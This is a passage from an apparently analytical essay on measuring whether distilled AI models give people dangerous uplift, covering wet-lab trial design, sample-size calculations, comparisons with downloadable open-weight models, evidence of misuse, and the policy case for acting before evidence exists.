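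The tasks should be harmless but require the same skills as the hazardous work, as the wet-lab trial's tasks did. Every substitute leaves something out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate steps into one project, so participants avoided difficulties that a real attempt would involve. But novices outside a trial could also ask a friend for help or take longer than eight weeks.

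One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others. Researchers also cannot recruit the people they worry about, so they have to use students and professionals as stand-ins, and a null result may not hold for the people of concern. Participants should include people with some laboratory training, because they are better placed than complete novices to catch a student model's mistakes.

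#### How many people it would take

In the wet-lab trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks. Suppose a team wants to detect a doubling, to 13.2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

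where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.066 and 0.132, it gives $7.85 \times 0.176 / 0.00436$, or about 320 people per group. Three groups would need 960 people. If each attended 37 four-hour sessions, as in the wet-lab trial, they would spend about 142,000 hours in the laboratory.

The number depends heavily on what the team compares.

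| Comparison | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling of the wet-lab trial's internet-only rate | 6.6% and 13.2% | about 320 |
| The same, with a 0.5% risk of a false alarm | 6.6% and 13.2% | about 540 |
| Distilled student against an original that already helps a little | 9% and 13.2% | about 875 |
| Doubling of an easier milestone | 20% and 40% | about 80 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% significance threshold for new claims about AI's effects. The third comparison isolates the effect of distillation. It needs the most participants because the original student model already gives people some help, which leaves a smaller difference to detect.

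Existing studies are far smaller. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, a gap of nearly 22 points. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against aiming for statistical power in uplift studies. It describes a team that ran volunteers through a test protocol and concluded that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for such studies. The paper recommends a detailed description of how people behave with the AI system, since regulators do not currently need a yes-or-no answer.

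Descriptive evidence is useful. SecureBio's researchers found that wrong advice about DNA pieces had misled many participants in the wet-lab trial only by reading notebooks and conversations. But a description of people working with a distilled student model can't show what they would have achieved with the original. A sensible compromise is a trial that records everything people do and uses an easier milestone as its main outcome. Such a trial may need only 80 people per group, but its main outcome would be less closely linked to finished work.

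Neither the company that built the student nor the one whose model it copied should run the trial. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its discussion of AI systems escaping human control, warns that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. The same concern applies here, since the teacher's owner gains if distillation looks dangerous and the student's developer gains if it looks harmless.

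### Comparison with models people can already download

The three-group trial measures what distillation did to one model. Whether releasing that model matters depends on what else is available, so the trial needs a fourth group that uses the best open-weight model people can already download. Suppose 8% of the group with the original student finish the task, compared with 14% of the group with the distilled student and 15% of the group with the existing open-weight model. In that case distillation improved the student, but releasing the distilled student would not give people a better tool than they already had.

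Small students are an exception. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors. A student that matched such a model but ran on an ordinary computer would give many more people the same ability. A small student should therefore be compared with the best existing model that its user could already run.

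Distillation also worsens the problem that Wallace and colleagues warned about, in which many small steps hide a large total rise. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called it a "boiling frog" problem. The best existing open model may itself be distilled, so distillation could have produced every one of those steps. Trials would show the total rise if each one included an internet-only group and tested every new student against the same frozen set of older models.

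Tse and colleagues recommend matching the depth of testing to how close an open model is to the best closed ones, with lighter checks for models well below them. That rule fits distilled students badly. A student can be far behind its teacher and still be ahead of every model that people can download, and only the comparison with downloadable models affects what a malicious user can newly do. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers repeat the affected safety tests whenever the training data or the later stages of training change materially. This suits students better, because training on a teacher's traces changes both.

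### Evidence of actual misuse

A confirmed case of someone using a distilled model to cause harm would be the most direct evidence, but it is easy to misread. Finding a model on an attacker's computer shows very little by itself. If 60% of people with similar skills use such models for ordinary purposes, about 60% of attackers will have one even if it never helps them. Stronger evidence would be a record of the attacker failing at a step, getting a correct answer from the model and then succeeding. It would be stronger still if the student model from before distillation answered the same question incorrectly.

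The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because nobody could see most of the cases that occurred. Tse and colleagues point out that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case back to a source. If investigators recognised the model's role in 5% of cases, there would still be a 36% chance that they had recognised it in none of the first 20 ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

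Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals to fill part of the gap, such as abuse of comparable closed models, monitoring of modified versions on public hosting sites, and shared systems for reporting incidents. These can reveal attempts to misuse models, but they can't show that the attempts succeeded or that distillation was the reason.

### What each type of evidence supports

Every type of evidence in the table supports a different conclusion, and the later ones generally cost more to obtain.

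| Evidence | What one can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Higher multiple-choice score after training | the student answers such questions better | whether it knows more, eliminates options better or has seen the questions |
| Higher score on new questions without answer options | it recalls or works out more answers | whether textbooks would have done the same, and whether it can use the answers |
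| Lead over every control copy on unseen tasks | the teacher's traces caused the gain | whether the gain is large enough to help anyone |
| Better written procedures, judged by experts who don't know the source | a skilled reader would get better advice | whether a novice could get that advice and carry it out |
| More completed attacks on practice networks than the control copies | distillation improved the student's own practical skill | how it would do against active defenders |
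| People do better with the distilled student than with the original | distillation makes these people more capable at these tasks | other people, other tasks and real hazards |
| People do better with it than with the best model they could already run | its release adds to what people can do | whether anyone would use it to cause harm |
| Confirmed misuse with a record of the model's part | it helped at least one person cause harm | how often this happens, and whether another model would have served |

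A claim about any of these is easier to check if it names the people, the task, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a similar template. A finding in this form might be that access to the distilled student rather than the original raised completion of a stand-in task from 9% to 13% among undergraduates over eight weeks. Putting "distillation gives dangerous uplift" in this form requires facts that a knowledge benchmark does not supply.

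### Whether to act before such evidence exists

The best evidence arrives late. Participants in the wet-lab trial finished on 22 August 2025, but the results came out on 18 February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A developer that waited for a trial of every student model would release almost nothing, but if governments waited, they might act only after thousands of people had downloaded the weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an international scientific report that calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible.

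Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, put more weight on the danger of waiting. They argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They compare current calls for evidence-based AI policy with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when similar language served to delay regulation and protect industry. They propose that regulation should first aim to find evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so. Their argument supports requiring earlier tests more than it supports banning models with high scores.

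The irreversibility argument applies more specifically to distilled open-weight students. Tse and colleagues reason that a company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall published weights. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one. Their position is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote the framework despite its commercial interest in looser rules. The Frontier Model Forum also treats copying a model's capability without its safeguards as a misuse risk, though its members sell the models that others copy.

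Others doubt that high proxy scores alone can justify precaution, though they don't argue against precaution itself. Hong and colleagues argue from their trial that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate a model's effect on laboratory work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues (2024) when it notes that nobody knows how much additional risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

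Restrictions also have drawbacks, which Tse and colleagues describe at length. Security teams run open models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks. Some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters. Organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own premises, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Small distilled models are especially useful for local work, so rules aimed at them would burden these users heavily.

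Part of this disagreement is about numbers, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose 5% of distilled students are dangerous. A high score on a proxy test turns up in 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 14\%.$$

Six out of seven high scores are false alarms, so the sceptics are right that the score overstates the risk. But the test is still informative, because a high score nearly triples the probability of danger and a low score reduces it to under 1%.

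Whether a 14% probability of danger justifies delaying a release depends on how much more harm would come from releasing a dangerous student than from delaying a harmless one. If the harm would be 30 times as great, a delay is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds about 3%. If it would be only 5 times as great, the probability has to exceed about 17%, so even a student with a high score should be released. Someone who fears an engineered outbreak will choose a ratio far above 30, while someone who thinks an equally capable model is already available will estimate that one more release does almost no harm.

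Releasing a model in stages makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through an online service, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Such a delay would leave time for the comparison of control copies and the runs on practice networks, but not for a trial with 960 people, so in biology a developer would still have to decide based on written tests and the results of earlier trials. Staged release also depends on the developer's cooperation, which is least likely from one that copied another company's model without permission.
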